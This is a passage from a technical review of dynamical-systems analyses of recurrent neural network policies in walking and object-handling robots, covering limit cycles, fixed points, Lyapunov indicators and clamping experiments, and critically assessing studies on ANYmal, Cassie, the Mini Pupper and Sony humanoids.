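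Plots of hidden states can mislead because they usually show only the first two principal components, the two directions along which the states vary most. Rush and colleagues plotted the network's motion near its fixed points on such a plane and saw a pull towards the attractors. When they ran the network freely, the state spiralled towards them. The plot didn't show this rotation because the state does not stay on the plane. For the same reason, a path that looks closed on a plot may not be, so Li and colleagues measure the distance between the start and end of each lap in the full hidden state.

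### From a repeating gait to a return map

To study the closed loop, the experimenter lets the robot walk at a constant command, without sensor noise, until its strides repeat. The experimenter then decides which moments of different strides correspond. A simple way is to start each stride at a footfall and divide the time until the next one evenly. Revzen and Kvalheim (2016), in *Bioinspired Legged Locomotion*, recommend estimating the phase, or position within the stride, from the whole movement. For a running cockroach, they plotted the velocity of each foot against its position, combined the six legs into one such plot, and used the angle around it as the phase. That angle grew steadily over many strides.

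States off the cycle must also be assigned a phase. In *Designing two-dimensional limit-cycle oscillators with prescribed trajectories and phase-response characteristics*, Namura, Ishii and Nakao (2023) give the usual definition, in which a disturbed state has the same phase as the state on the cycle with which it eventually synchronizes. All the states that share a phase form a surface called an *isochron*.

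To measure stability, the experimenter chooses a surface that the cycle crosses once per lap, known as a *Poincaré section*, and records where each lap crosses it. A policy that runs in discrete steps usually jumps over the surface, so the crossing point has to come from interpolation. The *return map* P takes one crossing to the next:

x(n+1) = P(x(n))

A limit cycle crosses the section at the same point every time, so that point is a fixed point of P. The eigenvalues of P's Jacobian there are the cycle's Floquet multipliers, except for the multiplier of 1 along the cycle, which is missing because the section removes that direction.

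Revzen and Kvalheim illustrated the procedure with a simulated cockroach. They placed the section at the top of each bounce, where height and forward speed describe the state. They started many runs with slightly different values, recorded the values at the top of the next bounce, and fitted a linear map to the pairs. The eigenvalues were a complex pair of magnitude below 0.5, so a deviation shrank by more than half at each step. They estimated the uncertainty by refitting the map to 1,000 random resamples of the data.

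For a robot policy, the Poincaré section has to cut through the joint state space of body and network. With 256 hidden components, fitting a linear return map takes at least 256 strides for the hidden state alone. In a simulator, the experimenter can avoid the fit by nudging one variable at a time and running one stride after each nudge. This isn't possible with recordings from a physical robot, and Hess, Berman and Kang note in *Robust gait stability analyses using dynamical machine learning* that Floquet estimates require a lot of data and are sensitive to measurement noise.

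Noise can also produce multipliers that look meaningful. Revzen and Kvalheim describe checking for this by repeating the analysis with the crossings paired at random. In one set of cockroach recordings with 27 dimensions, random effects could account for 21 of the multipliers, so the data supported at most six dimensions of real dynamics.

When a foot lands, its velocity changes abruptly, so the closed loop is not smooth and standard Floquet theory does not strictly apply. Revzen and Kvalheim cite results showing that, under suitable conditions, such a system still behaves like a smooth oscillator in the long run. However, the multipliers describe only small deviations. If a push makes the left foot land before the right instead of after it, the robot is outside the region where the fitted map is valid.

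### Timed pushes

The multipliers give the rate of recovery but not the lasting change in timing. To measure this change, the experimenter pushes the body or the hidden state at a chosen phase, waits for the gait to recover, and compares its phase with that of an identical run without the push. Repeating this at different phases of the cycle gives a *phase response curve*.

On the circle at r = 1 from the first section, the effect of a push depends on the phase φ at which it is applied. Adding 0.1 to the state's x coordinate at φ = 0° moves the state straight outwards, and its timing is unchanged once it returns to the circle. At φ = 90°, the same push points along the circle and permanently delays the cycle by 5.7°. Rush and colleagues found the same contrast in their walking policy when they applied a push along the cycle and then across it.

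A push at right angles to the cycle can change the timing. If the state travels faster outside the cycle than on it, an outward push will put it ahead by the time it returns. The change in timing depends on the isochrons, which need not meet the cycle at right angles.

Phase responses can also distinguish between controllers. Revzen and Kvalheim had a simulated cockroach run over a bump, a step and a ramp under two control schemes. They subtracted the steady advance of the phase, and the remaining curves differed visibly between the two schemes, although phase was the only quantity measured.

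### The growth rate of a small gap

Another measure of stability needs neither a section nor a phase. The experimenter runs the system twice, the second time with a tiny change to the starting state, and records the distance δ between the runs at each step. The *finite-time Lyapunov indicator* is the average growth rate of that distance over K steps:

λ = (1/K) Σ ln[δ(t+k+1) / δ(t+k)], for k from 0 to K−1

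The runs approach each other when λ is negative and separate when it is positive. The intermediate distances cancel in the sum, so λ equals ln[δ(t+K)/δ(t)]/K and depends only on the first and last distances. Li and colleagues use this indicator with K = 1,000 and divide by K−1 instead of K, which makes almost no difference. They describe negative values as the defining signature of limit cycles.

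That reading is too strong. In the circle example, a push across the cycle shrinks by a fifth per step, but a push along it never shrinks. A push midway between the two leaves a gap that settles at about 70 per cent of its original size. A self-sustained rhythm in a smooth closed loop with no clock normally has this neutral direction, so for most pushes λ approaches zero as K grows.

Clearly negative values in every direction have other explanations. The network may be contracting and receiving a periodic input, like the clock-driven unit of the previous section, or it may be resting at an attracting fixed point. Li and colleagues prove that if a contracting network with a periodic input stays within a contracting region, it has exactly one repeating path there, and all nearby trajectories converge on it.

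A cycle can also lose its neutral direction by locking to the time steps. Suppose the angle φ in the circle example advances by 10° minus 0.057° × sin(36φ) at each step. This tiny correction pulls the angle towards the nearest multiple of 10°, so runs that start at 1° and 3° now merge. Every small deviation eventually dies out, although the system still produces its own rhythm. The table gives the values for each case, ignoring rounding error.

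| System | Direction of the push | Growth rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| Attracting circle, 10° per step | Across the cycle | −0.22 |
| Attracting circle, 10° per step | Along the cycle | 0 |
| Attracting circle, 10° per step | Midway between the two | −0.0003 over 1,000 steps |
| Circle locked to multiples of 10° | Along the cycle | −0.04 |
| Contracting unit driven by a clock | Any | −0.05 |

A negative value therefore shows that the movement is stable, but not where the rhythm comes from. In a maze, where the agent can only choose among four moves, a small nudge to the hidden state may leave every choice unchanged. If so, the observations repeat exactly, and the test measures the same thing as replaying recorded inputs.

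At −0.05 per step, a gap shrinks by a factor of more than 10²¹ in 1,000 steps and disappears into rounding error long before the end. The experimenter must either use a shorter run or enlarge the gap at intervals and account for those enlargements in the sum. Both runs must use the same random numbers, or the noise will separate them.

Checking the Jacobian at each point of the cycle is no substitute. Imagine a cycle of two steps with the Jacobians

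A = [ 0.5, 2 ; 0, 0.5 ] and B = [ 0.5, 0 ; 2, 0.5 ]

The eigenvalues of both matrices are 0.5, so each step looks stable on its own. But the product AB has an eigenvalue of about 4.5, so a small deviation more than quadruples with each pass around the cycle. Eisenmann and colleagues therefore judge the stability of a k-cycle by the product of its Jacobians. Li and colleagues examined the eigenvalues at 50 successive points of a maze agent's cycle and found that they indicated stability at every point. This suggests that the cycle is stable, but the paired runs are better evidence.

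### Clamping and replacing hidden states

These measurements describe the dynamics but don't show which parts of the hidden state the behaviour depends on. One way to find out is to clamp some units and see how the movement changes. Clamping a unit to its average over the cycle removes only its rhythm and keeps its constant contribution to the motors. Setting it to zero instead may push it far outside its usual range, so any failure could be due to the unfamiliar value.

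If the robot keeps walking with every hidden unit clamped in this way, the gait does not require a changing memory, and the rhythm comes from the body or from a periodic input such as a clock. If the robot stops, that does not show that the network contains an oscillator. In the network-and-leg example, clamping h at its average of zero brings the leg to rest, so the hidden unit is necessary for the rhythm even though the network contains no oscillator. Clamping only a few units can fail to reveal their role, because the others may carry the same signal.

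Experimenters can test what the hidden state stores by replacing it with the state from another phase of the gait or from another behaviour. If the movement changes to match the inserted state, that state held the phase or the choice of behaviour. Rush and colleagues mention an earlier study that inactivated hidden units in a simulated rodent and inserted states from other behaviours. Li and colleagues refined the test by keeping selected directions of a stored state and randomising the rest, which shows which directions the agent needs.

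They also tested whether a repeating path could sustain itself. They replayed a recorded cycle of observations to networks started from many random hidden states, waited for them to settle, and compared the resulting actions with the recorded ones. Many of the paths were stable but produced the wrong actions. If the networks had been connected to the real environment, those actions would have changed the observations and the path would have broken down. This check separates paths that exist only under replay from those that could occur in use. But a contracting network that doesn't oscillate without periodic input can still pass if its actions reproduce the observations that drive it.

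## What has been found inside recurrent walking policies?

The most detailed measurements come from three studies of one simulated robot, the ANYmal, by Eugene Rush and his colleagues at the University of Colorado Boulder: *From Data-Fitting to Discovery* (Rush, Jayaram and Humbert, May 2023), *A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots* (June 2023), and *Neural dynamics of robust legged robots* (Rush, Heckman and colleagues, April 2024).

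In all three studies, the policy's memory is an LSTM with 128 cells. The group trained it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a policy in small steps towards higher reward, mainly rewarding it for matching a commanded velocity. The studies differ in the terrain and pushes used in training, and in how far back in time the training algorithm could trace the effects of memory.

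### One orbit for each way of walking

In the May 2023 study, Rush and colleagues recorded the cell states while the robot walked forwards at 2 m/s, then averaged them over many strides. Plotted along the three directions of greatest variation, the averaged states traced roughly an ellipse. The 12 motor torques traced a figure eight with two sharp bends.

They then pushed the robot by suddenly changing its body's velocity. The cell states left the ellipse and returned to it within one to two strides. Rush and colleagues took this as confirmation of a stable limit cycle, but when they described the experiment again in *Neural dynamics of robust legged robots*, they wrote only that the recovery "suggests" one. The weaker claim is safer because the plot shows one robot after one push. The legs also stayed connected throughout, so the recovery is a property of the closed loop of network and body.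 The network-and-leg example, which contains no oscillator, would recover in the same way.

The orbit changes with the commanded speed. As the command rose from 0.8 to 2.0 m/s, the ellipse stretched but kept its general shape, and the stride frequency rose from about 1.8 to 2.3 strides per second. Rush and colleagues constructed a "speed axis", along which the orbits appear as a stack of separate rings. They chose that axis to separate the rings as much as possible, which partly explains why the stack looks so neat, but the orbits did not visibly overlap on the ordinary axes either.

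In 2024 they measured such differences using *subspace overlap*, which is how well the ten main directions of the activity in one gait reconstruct the activity in another, relative to the other gait's own ten directions. A value of 1 means that the two sets of directions do equally well. The mean overlap was 0.40 when they reversed the turning command, 0.24 when they reversed the forward command, and 0.26 when they reversed the sideways command. A single network therefore uses largely different directions of its hidden state for walking forwards and backwards, so anyone comparing two separately trained policies has to give both the same command.

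Differences in the robot's body can also separate recurrent activity. *Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) examines a network that predicts the movements of four-legged robots of various builds. Its recurrent state forms a separate cluster for each build, with a gradient of forward speed inside each cluster. Some clustering is expected because the network receives a description of the body at every step. The plots show where the states lie but not how they change over time, so it is unclear whether the robots share a cycle that is shifted to a different region for each build.

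The May 2023 study is also the only one of the three ANYmal papers to compare seeds. Rush and colleagues report that independently trained agents differed in the activity of individual units, but that the overall structure of the activity was "nearly identical". This gives some support to the idea of shared solutions, but the comparison covers the geometry of the networks' activity, not their update rule, and the networks had the same architecture, robot and training.

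### Tangling

Rush and colleagues wanted to know whether the ellipse and the figure eight reflect a real difference between memory and motor output. They borrowed a measure from research on monkeys, *trajectory tangling*, which is high when a system passes through nearly the same state twice while moving in different directions:

Q(t) = max over t′ of ‖ẋ(t) − ẋ(t′)‖² / (‖x(t) − x(t′)‖² + ε)

Here x is the state, ẋ is its rate of change, and t′ runs over all the other moments in the data. The constant ε is a tenth of the variance of x and prevents division by zero.

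For example, any two states on the circle (cos t, sin t) are as far apart as their velocities, so Q is always slightly below 1. The figure eight (sin t, sin 2t) passes through its centre twice per lap, with velocities (1, 2) and (−1, 2). The squared difference between these velocities is 4, the distance between the states is zero and ε is 0.1, so Q is 40 at the centre.

A network with constant input cannot follow the figure eight, because its update rule assigns only one next state to each state. It would need a third dimension to keep the two passes through the crossing point apart. Even if the passes only came close to each other, a little noise could switch the state from one branch to the other. We would therefore expect low tangling in a system that relies on its own dynamics and has to tolerate noise.

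In the ANYmal policy, tangling was lower in the LSTM than in the motor torques. The difference held within a single stride, across speeds, and when Rush and colleagues compared opposite movements such as walking forwards and backwards. The LSTM only partly resembled the motor cortex of monkeys, where activity circled in the same direction whether the animal pedalled forwards or backwards. The LSTM's activity reversed direction, but it still avoided tangling because the two orbits lay in different parts of its state space.

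None of this shows that the LSTM generates the rhythm. Two leaky units driven by a clock's sine and cosine also trace a circle, with Q below 1. An LSTM cell also adds each new contribution to most of what it already holds, which shrinks the signal's fast components relative to its slow ones. That alone could turn a jagged input into something like an ellipse. Rush and colleagues found more tangling when they trained an agent that also received its own motor commands as input, so the measure depends partly on the network's inputs.

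### Fixed points with the senses at zero

In the June 2023 study, Rush and colleagues looked for fixed points and compared two networks trained with different *truncation lengths*. The truncation length is the number of time steps back through which the training algorithm traces each weight's effect, and it is limited to reduce computation. The two lengths were 16 and 4 steps, or 320 and 80 ms at 20 ms per step. If the robot takes 2.3 strides per second, as it did in the other studies, the longer window covers about three quarters of a stride and the shorter one less than a fifth.

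The researchers pushed the walking robots sideways for 100 or 200 ms to see which network was more robust, then searched for fixed points with all sensory input set to zero.

| | Truncation 16 | Truncation 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest pushes reliably survived, in each direction | 3.5 and 3 times body weight | 2.5 and 1.5 times body weight |
| Fixed points | 3 | 7 |
| Attractors | 2 | 2 |
| Saddles | 1 | 4 |
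| Marginally stable points | 0 | 1 |
| Told to stand still | Balances without stepping | Steps in place |

In the robust network, the saddle lies between the two attractors, and its one unstable direction points towards them. All three fixed points sit in the middle of the loop that the hidden state follows during walking. When Rush and colleagues released the isolated network near each fixed point, the state spiralled into one of the attractors. They report no limit cycle. The robust network's walking rhythm therefore appears to depend on feedback through the body, as in the network-and-leg example.

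That conclusion is tentative because the runs began near the fixed points and could have missed a cycle further out, where the walking orbit lies. The runs also used zero input, which includes the command to stop, so the network might still oscillate on its own when commanded to walk at 2 m/s.

Adding up a score for each fixed point partly checks whether the search found them all. A fixed point scores +1 if an even number of its real eigenvalues exceed 1, and −1 if an odd number do. An LSTM's state stays bounded under constant input because each cell keeps only part of its old content, so the scores must add up to 1 as long as no eigenvalue equals exactly 1. The robust network passes, with +1 for each attractor and −1 for the saddle, although the search could still have missed a pair whose scores cancel. In the other network, the attractors contribute 2, so the remaining five points must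 contribute −1. That is impossible if each of the four saddles has only one unstable direction, with a real eigenvalue above 1.

If the marginally stable point's borderline eigenvalue is near 1, a small change in the constant input could remove or split the point, and the count would no longer be seven.

The fixed points do not easily explain the stepping in place. At an attractor, the network sends a constant command to the motors, and constant torques do not make a robot step. The movement must come either from a cycle in the isolated network, which a search for fixed points would not detect, or from feedback through the legs, whose sensors stop reading zero once the robot moves. Rush and colleagues instead point to the constants that the earlier layers add, and expect that without them both networks would settle at an attractor and both robots would stand still. If so, the stepping depends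 on the constant input as much as on the number of saddles.

### Pushing the hidden state

In the same study, Rush and colleagues disturbed the hidden state while the robot walked at 2 m/s. A push along the first principal component, applied while the hidden state was moving in that direction, shifted the timing of the gait. The 2024 paper describes this shift as a persistent offset. The same push hardly affected the gait when applied later, when it pointed across the hidden state's path. A push along the fourth component also had little effect. The robot kept walking in all three trials.

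The isolated network came to rest, so the lasting shift is more likely to come from the feedback loop through the body than from an internal oscillator. A replay test could distinguish between the two. The three trials also don't rule out that the robot was easier to disturb at the point in the stride where it was pushed along the path than at the point where it was pushed across it. Rush and colleagues acknowledge that they need to test more of the gait cycle.

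### Do more fixed points make a network fragile?

Rush and colleagues conclude that fragile controllers have more saddles, based on one network at each truncation length. If that were generally true, an engineer could judge a policy's robustness from its isolated dynamics. The study includes 20,400 simulated pushes, but the 100 robots in each batch all ran the same weights, so the pushes measure how a given network responds, not how much networks vary. The supplement lists the second network's seven fixed points but adds no further seeds. With another pair of seeds, both networks could have had five fixed points.

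Truncation length and training time are alternative explanations. Training over a short window may leave a network with stray saddles and also make it worse at recovering from pushes, without either causing the other. According to the abstract of Rush's thesis, *Neural Basis of Locomotion in Legged Robots* (2024), the arrangement of fixed points becomes more complex as training goes on. Policies usually improve during training, so this finding is some evidence against the idea that complexity is a sign of fragility. A fair comparison therefore needs networks at the same stage of training.

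The May 2023 network had a truncation length of 4, the same as the later "fragile" network, yet its orbit was smooth and untangled, and it returned to that orbit after a push. These properties evidently do not require the longer truncation window.

Rush and colleagues also trained a feedforward policy. When all the policies were trained without pushes, it withstood them better than either LSTM. Adding random pushes of up to 0.23 times body weight to the training helped the short-window LSTM a little, but it still did worse than the feedforward policy. The long-window LSTM improved a great deal and became the most robust of all. The feedforward policy has no hidden state, so the number of fixed points cannot explain its robustness. Its result also supports the view that the ANYmal's rhythm can come from the legs and a set of reflexes, as it does in the memoryless bipeds of Solomon and colleagues.

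### What the memory contributes

In the 2024 study, Rush and colleagues kept the truncation length at 16 and varied the training conditions instead. They trained a Baseline policy on flat ground and a Terrain policy on slopes, rough ground and stairs that became harder as it improved. They trained a Disturbance policy on flat ground with random pushes, and a Terrain-Disturbance policy on the varied terrain with random pushes. They then pushed each robot sideways for 80 ms at various points in its stride and counted how many recovered.

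Averaged over the stride, 54.1 per cent of the Terrain-Disturbance robots recovered from a push of 3.5 times body weight, compared with 3.6 per cent for the Terrain policy and none for the other two. Recovery depended strongly on timing. The best policy recovered in 98 per cent of trials when the push came just after the left front and right hind feet had landed, but in only 5 per cent when it came 200 ms later.

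Random pushes during training did not help on flat ground. Rush and colleagues suggest that robots on difficult terrain often lost their balance and so learned to regain it. Under the most robust policy, the robot recovered by swinging its right hind leg far out to the side, and the thesis reports similar recoveries in robots with other bodies. Different internal dynamics could produce this similarity in behaviour.

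These four networks would allow a better test of the link between fixed points and fragility, because they share an architecture and a truncation length but have recovery rates ranging from zero to over a half. The study does not report their fixed points. Even a clear difference in fixed points would be hard to interpret, because the four policies also walk differently. The Baseline and Disturbance robots sometimes have three or four feet on the ground, while the Terrain-Disturbance robot usually has two.

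Rush and colleagues clamped chosen units at their average over the gait cycle. With every recurrent unit clamped, the robot still walked, but at 1.6 m/s instead of 2 m/s. Current sensor readings can pass through the LSTM to the motors even when its memory is frozen, and they were evidently enough to sustain a gait. The policy had no clock signal, so the rhythm in this condition had to arise through the body.

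This result suggests that walking without a working memory is not a mark of fragility. In the abstract of a June 2023 study, Rush and colleagues say that fragile agents keep walking when the recurrent state is set to zero, and they attribute this to weak recurrence and a greater reliance on the senses. Although clamping the memory is not identical to setting it to zero, the 2024 policy also kept walking with its memory clamped, and it belonged to a set of experiments on their most robust controller.

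Memory mattered much more for recovery. Rush and colleagues applied a push of 3.5 times body weight while clamping random groups of units. They timed the push for the most favourable moment, when the intact policy almost always recovers. By comparing trials with and without each unit clamped, they identified seven memory cells whose clamping often coincided with failure. Clamping just those seven cut the recovery rate from 100 per cent to 3 per cent. When cells were chosen at random, nearly all 128 had to be clamped before the rate fell that low. Sensory input was just as important. Recovery fell to zero when the policy lost either its sideways velocity or its joint angles, and to 12 per cent when it lost its roll rate.

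A walking policy may get its rhythm largely from the body and use its memory to respond to unexpected disturbances. Comparing policies only during steady walking could therefore miss the dynamics that depend on memory. The seven cells cannot be compared directly across networks because unit numbering is arbitrary, so cell 13 in one network has no particular counterpart in another. It would be more informative to know whether policies trained from other seeds also concentrate recovery in a few cells, or in a few directions of the hidden state.

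### A biped with a clock

An older result shows how easily a clock can account for a cycle. In *Learning Memory-Based Control for Human-Scale Bipedal Locomotion*, Siekmann, Valluri and colleagues (2020) trained LSTM policies for Cassie, a two-legged robot. Each policy had two layers of 128 units and received the sine and cosine of a clock along with the robot's state and a speed command. It was rewarded for imitating a recorded walk with the same period as the clock.

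When Siekmann and colleagues plotted the hidden state on two principal components, it jumped around a loop of 28 distinct clusters, one for each tick of the clock's cycle. They suggest that LSTMs may have an advantage in learning cyclic behaviour. However, a feedforward policy with the same inputs also showed highly cyclic activity, though less neatly divided, and it has no memory for storing a rhythm. Clusters that line up with the ticks are what we would expect if the clock input were driving the cycle. Rush and colleagues later called the cyclic activity unsurprising because walking is itself cyclic.

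Siekmann and colleagues saw no theoretical reason why a recurrent policy should need a clock, but they could not train any policy to walk on the real robot without one. This does not prove that the LSTM was unable to oscillate, because the reward also followed a schedule that the network could read only from the clock. They do not report what happens to the hidden state when the clock stops.

Siekmann and colleagues varied the simulated robot's masses, joint damping and centre of mass during training, and found that the LSTM's memory could encode such properties. The memory therefore seems to have served another purpose, as on the ANYmal. In a test on ten sets of physical parameters, these LSTMs stayed upright for the full 40 seconds on every set, while feedforward policies with the same training lasted 22 seconds on average.

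The paper reports ten networks trained with different seeds in each condition, more than any of the ANYmal studies report. Comparing these networks could help determine whether separately trained policies share dynamics, but the paper shows the hidden activity of only one LSTM. If all ten showed 28 clusters, their common clock would be enough to explain the similarity.

### A claimed pattern generator on a cheap robot

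In *Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware*, Weddington, Ölveczky and Baccus (2026) claim that a walking policy has learned to be a central pattern generator. The policy controls the Mini Pupper 2, a four-legged robot that costs about $300. The robot's motors respond to commands after a delay of 76 ms, so its sensor readings always reflect an outdated command. The policy uses an LSTM to map 60 inputs to joint positions and has no clock or built-in oscillator. Weddington and colleagues argue that the delay pushed it to generate its own rhythm, much as an animal's spinal cord does.

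Their main evidence is that the LSTM's cell state traced an ellipse and continued to do so when they delayed the joint readings by a further 160 or 320 ms. A feedforward policy did much worse, and at the longest delay its commanded movements shrank to about a third the size of the LSTM's. This is good evidence that the LSTM is robust to delay. But its gait repeated 5.3 times per second in this test, so an extra 320 ms shifted the joint readings by about 1.7 cycles, which changed their phase but still gave the network a repeating signal. A contracting network would trace the same kind of loop in response to such a signal.

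On the real robot, the policy still received feedback, although they describe it as running "open-loop". A second network predicted the joint positions from the policy's own commands, and these predictions replaced the joint sensor readings. The policy also received the measured rotation and tilt of the body. Its commands therefore still affected its joint inputs, but through a model of the legs instead of the legs themselves. In the network-and-leg example, this would be like simulating the leg inside the computer, which would preserve the rhythm.

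Weddington and colleagues also set all the joint readings to zero. The LSTM's gait then had a correlation of 0.83 with its normal gait, and the feedforward policy's gait had a correlation of 0.70 with its own. The feedforward policy has no hidden state, so other inputs must have sustained its gait. Both policies still received the movements of the body and their own previous actions, and a network that reads its last action can use it as a simple memory. The LSTM's result therefore doesn't show that it can keep a rhythm without sensory input.

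The gait's timing does suggest that the rhythm arises inside the controller. The policy made 50 decisions per second in simulation and 25 on the robot, and the gait slowed from 5.3 to 2.8 cycles per second, so each stride took about nine decisions in both cases. If the mechanics of the legs set the pace, there is no obvious reason why halving the decision rate would double the time per stride. The most likely source of the rhythm is the LSTM together with the model that predicts its joints, and the two combined may well be a pattern generator if that model counts as part of the controller. The timing doesn't show whether the LSTM is one by itself. It is also unclear whether other seeds would produce the same result, since the repeated traces in the paper come from one network in several simulated environments.

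The study also does not show whether other architectures would reach the same solution, because a GRU and a transformer failed to learn a gait within the training budget. The looping hidden states that Li and colleagues found in 2026 are not direct evidence about walking policies, as they came from agents in mazes and video games. For the Mini Pupper's LSTM, the direct test is to hold all 60 inputs constant, including the previous actions, at values from the middle of a stride. Weddington and colleagues do not report running this test or searching for fixed points.

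## What has been found inside recurrent policies for reaching and handling objects?

A walking robot repeats much the same movement at every stride. A robot that picks up a cup has to reach once, stop, close its fingers and hold on, and it may then have to turn the cup several times. A policy for this task might need both fixed points and limit cycles in the same network, and a way to move between them.

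Researchers have measured less in recurrent policies for reaching and handling objects than in those for walking. The clearest map of fixed points and limit cycles in one network comes from a robot arm that handled no object. Most experiments with real objects show behaviour that attractors would explain, but do not locate the attractors.

### What the tasks lead us to expect

The table lists predictions of what each part of a manipulation task would require. The last column shows how little these predictions constrain the network itself.

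| What the hand has to do | What the closed loop needs | What the isolated network could have |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a posture or a grip | An attracting fixed point | A fixed point that stores the posture, or almost no memory if the sensors report the error |
| Reach once and stop | A transient that ends at a fixed point | A transient of its own, or a response to changing sensor readings |
| Turn an object repeatedly | A stable limit cycle | A limit cycle, or a contracting network that the object's movement drives |
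| Change behaviour at contact | A switch from one movement to another | A different fixed point for each touch reading, or several attractors under the same reading |

The two possibilities in the last row differ in what happens after the touch ends. Take the single unit from the section on finding fixed points, h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t) + u), and let u be a touch sensor that reads 1 during contact and 0 otherwise. Without contact, the unit has attractors at about −0.96 and 0.96. Suppose it starts at the lower one. If the hand brushes an object for two steps, the unit rises to −0.42 and then falls back. If the hand grasps the object for three steps, the unit passes zero and goes on to the upper attractor. It stays there after the object is gone, so its state still records the grasp.

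If the unit's connection to itself is weakened, so that h(t+1) = tanh(0.5h(t) + u), the unit has a single fixed point, at zero without contact and at about 0.90 during contact. After release, h falls to 0.05 in four steps. A robot with either unit could close its fingers on contact, so an experimenter could not determine which kind of switch the policy uses by watching the fingers close.

### An arm that learned to stop and to cycle

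Jun Tani's group at the RIKEN Brain Science Institute has studied these questions on real robots for many years, often with Sony engineers. Tani and Ito (2003), in *Self-Organization of Behavioral Primitives as Multiple Attractor Dynamics*, taught a four-joint arm five movements. In three of them the hand moved to a position and stopped, and in the other two it went back and forth between two positions. A trainer guided the arm by a handle, and a small recurrent network learned to predict the next joint angles and camera reading from the current ones. The predicted angles served as the motor command.

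The network also had four inputs called *parametric biases*. Training adjusted their values along with the weights, and each movement got its own four values. To make the arm perform a movement, the experimenters held the biases at that movement's values. When they changed the values during a run, the arm switched from one cyclic movement to the other and then to a movement that stopped.

A bias is a constant input, so each setting defines a separate dynamical system. Tani and Ito mapped these systems by varying two of the biases in steps of 0.1. At each setting they ran the network for 200 steps and examined the last 100. At some settings the joint angles stopped changing, and at others they repeated in a cycle. The training sequences lasted only 20 to 60 steps, so the network was not just replaying a memorized training sequence.

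The border between the regions was irregular, and in places a small change in a bias greatly changed the period or amplitude of the cycle. Tani and Ito suggest that the map was irregular because the network was trained on two different kinds of movement. In related work with movements that differed only in period and amplitude, the group found a smooth map. If Tani and Ito are right, the choice of training movements affects how the attractors are arranged even when the network stays the same.

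Tani and Ito's map has limits. When the angles kept changing without repeating, they recorded the period as longer than 100 steps, though they note that the network might have been approaching a fixed point very slowly. Runs from a single starting state could also miss other attractors at the same setting. Convergence to a repeating pattern is good evidence of an attracting cycle, but they did not measure how quickly the network recovers from a disturbance.

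Tani and Ito ran the network in what they call closed-loop mode, where its predictions replaced the sensor readings as its next inputs. The arm was not involved. This setup differs from both the closed loop of policy and body and the isolated network under constant input. It corresponds to deleting the error term in the estimator example. The network and its predictions together can generate a cycle without a rhythmic input, but the cycle might not survive if the network instead received frozen sensor readings.

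### A ball, two hands and a slow variable

The same group then studied object handling in *Dynamic and interactive generation of object handling behaviors* (Ito, Noda and colleagues, 2006). They used QRIO, a small humanoid robot built by Sony, seated at a table with a ball 6 cm across. People guided its arms through two activities: batting the ball from side to side with alternate hands, and lifting it between both hands and letting it drop. The network learned from six recordings of each activity, each four to six seconds long, and none of them included a switch between activities.

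This time the robot adjusted its own two biases at every step to reduce its prediction errors over the last 30 steps (1.5 seconds). The biases carried information from step to step, so they belong to the hidden state, though they changed more slowly than the rest of it.

The robot kept the ball rolling even though the ball never moved exactly as in training. When a person stopped the ball in front of it, the biases drifted to new values, and about 140 steps (seven seconds) later the robot began to lift the ball instead. Ito and colleagues "speculate" that this robustness comes from attractors in the joint dynamics of the network and the ball. That seems plausible for the closed loop, but it leaves open how much of the rhythm comes from the network.

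Their analysis gives some evidence on that point. They replayed recorded ball movements to the network with its biases fixed halfway between the settings for the two activities. The network predicted both kinds of ball movement nearly as well as it did at the setting for each activity, and it produced the matching arm movements. Because the biases were fixed, only the ball's movement could have determined which activity the network produced. We would expect this of a driven cycle, but a network with two cycles of its own could also synchronize with whichever ball movement it received.

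Ito and colleagues also mapped the prediction error over the two biases and found two bowl-shaped regions, one for rolling and one for lifting. The biases move downhill on this error, so the bottom of each bowl is roughly an attracting fixed point for them. However, the researchers calculated the error separately for each ball movement and then overlaid the maps, so the two bowls are not evidence that two attractors exist at once for the same ball movement. When the person stopped the ball, the error map changed and the biases moved with it.

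### Changing the robot's mind about a block

A second experiment comes closer to showing two alternatives in one situation. The robot faced a yellow, a blue and a red block in a fixed layout, and it learned to put either the yellow or the red block on top of the blue one. Nothing in the scene indicated which to choose. While the robot was reaching for the yellow block, a person took hold of its arm and steered it towards the red one. The arm resisted at first, then gave way. After the person let go, the robot continued towards the red block, missed its grip, returned to its starting position and succeeded on the second try.

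So the same layout of blocks led to different actions depending on what had happened before, and the second choice persisted after the guidance ended. This resembles the touch unit with two attractors. Ito and colleagues repeated the guidance at three stages of the reach to find out when the robot could switch actions. In separate trials, they added a false offset to the joint readings for 15 steps and checked whether the robot still finished the task.

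| Stage of the reach | Switches after guidance | Largest offset survived | Smallest offset that caused failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the block | 3 of 3 | 0.5% | 5% |
| In between | 0 of 3 | 5% | 15% |
| Near the block | 0 of 3 | 15% | None found |

As the robot approached the block, it became harder to divert and harder to disrupt. Ito and colleagues picture this as a landscape with two valleys, where the valley for the chosen block deepens during the reach and the other becomes shallower. This landscape is only a sketch, since they did not calculate it for this task. In terms of basins, the hidden state would start near the boundary between two of them and then move away from it.

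Other explanations remain possible. The biases need time to respond to guidance, and less time is left near the end of a reach. An offset applied late also has less of the movement left to disrupt. With three attempts at each stage, a switch that works one time in three could easily fail all three times. Prediction errors were at least comparable in the failed and successful attempts, which is evidence against the person simply having pushed less in the failed ones.

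Contact played little part in these results. The robot's palm sensor triggered the grip while people were teaching it, but a learned command opened and closed the hand when the robot worked alone. The change of target that Ito and colleagues observed happened before contact, so the experiment does not test how a policy's dynamics change when the fingers touch an object.

### Goals stored in the starting state

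A constant bias can select which movement a network makes, and so can the initial hidden state. In *Learning Multiple Goal-Directed Actions through Self-Organization of a Dynamic Neural Network Model*, Nishimoto, Namikawa and Tani (2008) trained one network to make a Sony humanoid grasp a block and then lift it, move it left or move it right. Training adjusted the weights, which all three actions shared, and two components of the initial hidden state, which differed between recordings.

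The robot approaches and grasps the block in much the same way whichever action comes next, so sensory input carries little information about the goal during that time and the hidden state has to preserve it. A strongly contracting network would lose that information. The network needs either separate basins of attraction for the three goals or a transient slow enough to outlast the approach. Nishimoto and colleagues made a slow transient easier to achieve by giving the memory units a longer time constant than the sensory units.

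Yamashita and Tani (2008), in *Emergence of Functional Hierarchy in a Multiple Timescale Neural Network Model*, took this further by dividing the memory in two. Each unit followed a rule of the form

u(t+1) = (1 − 1/τ) · u(t) + (1/τ) · (weighted input)

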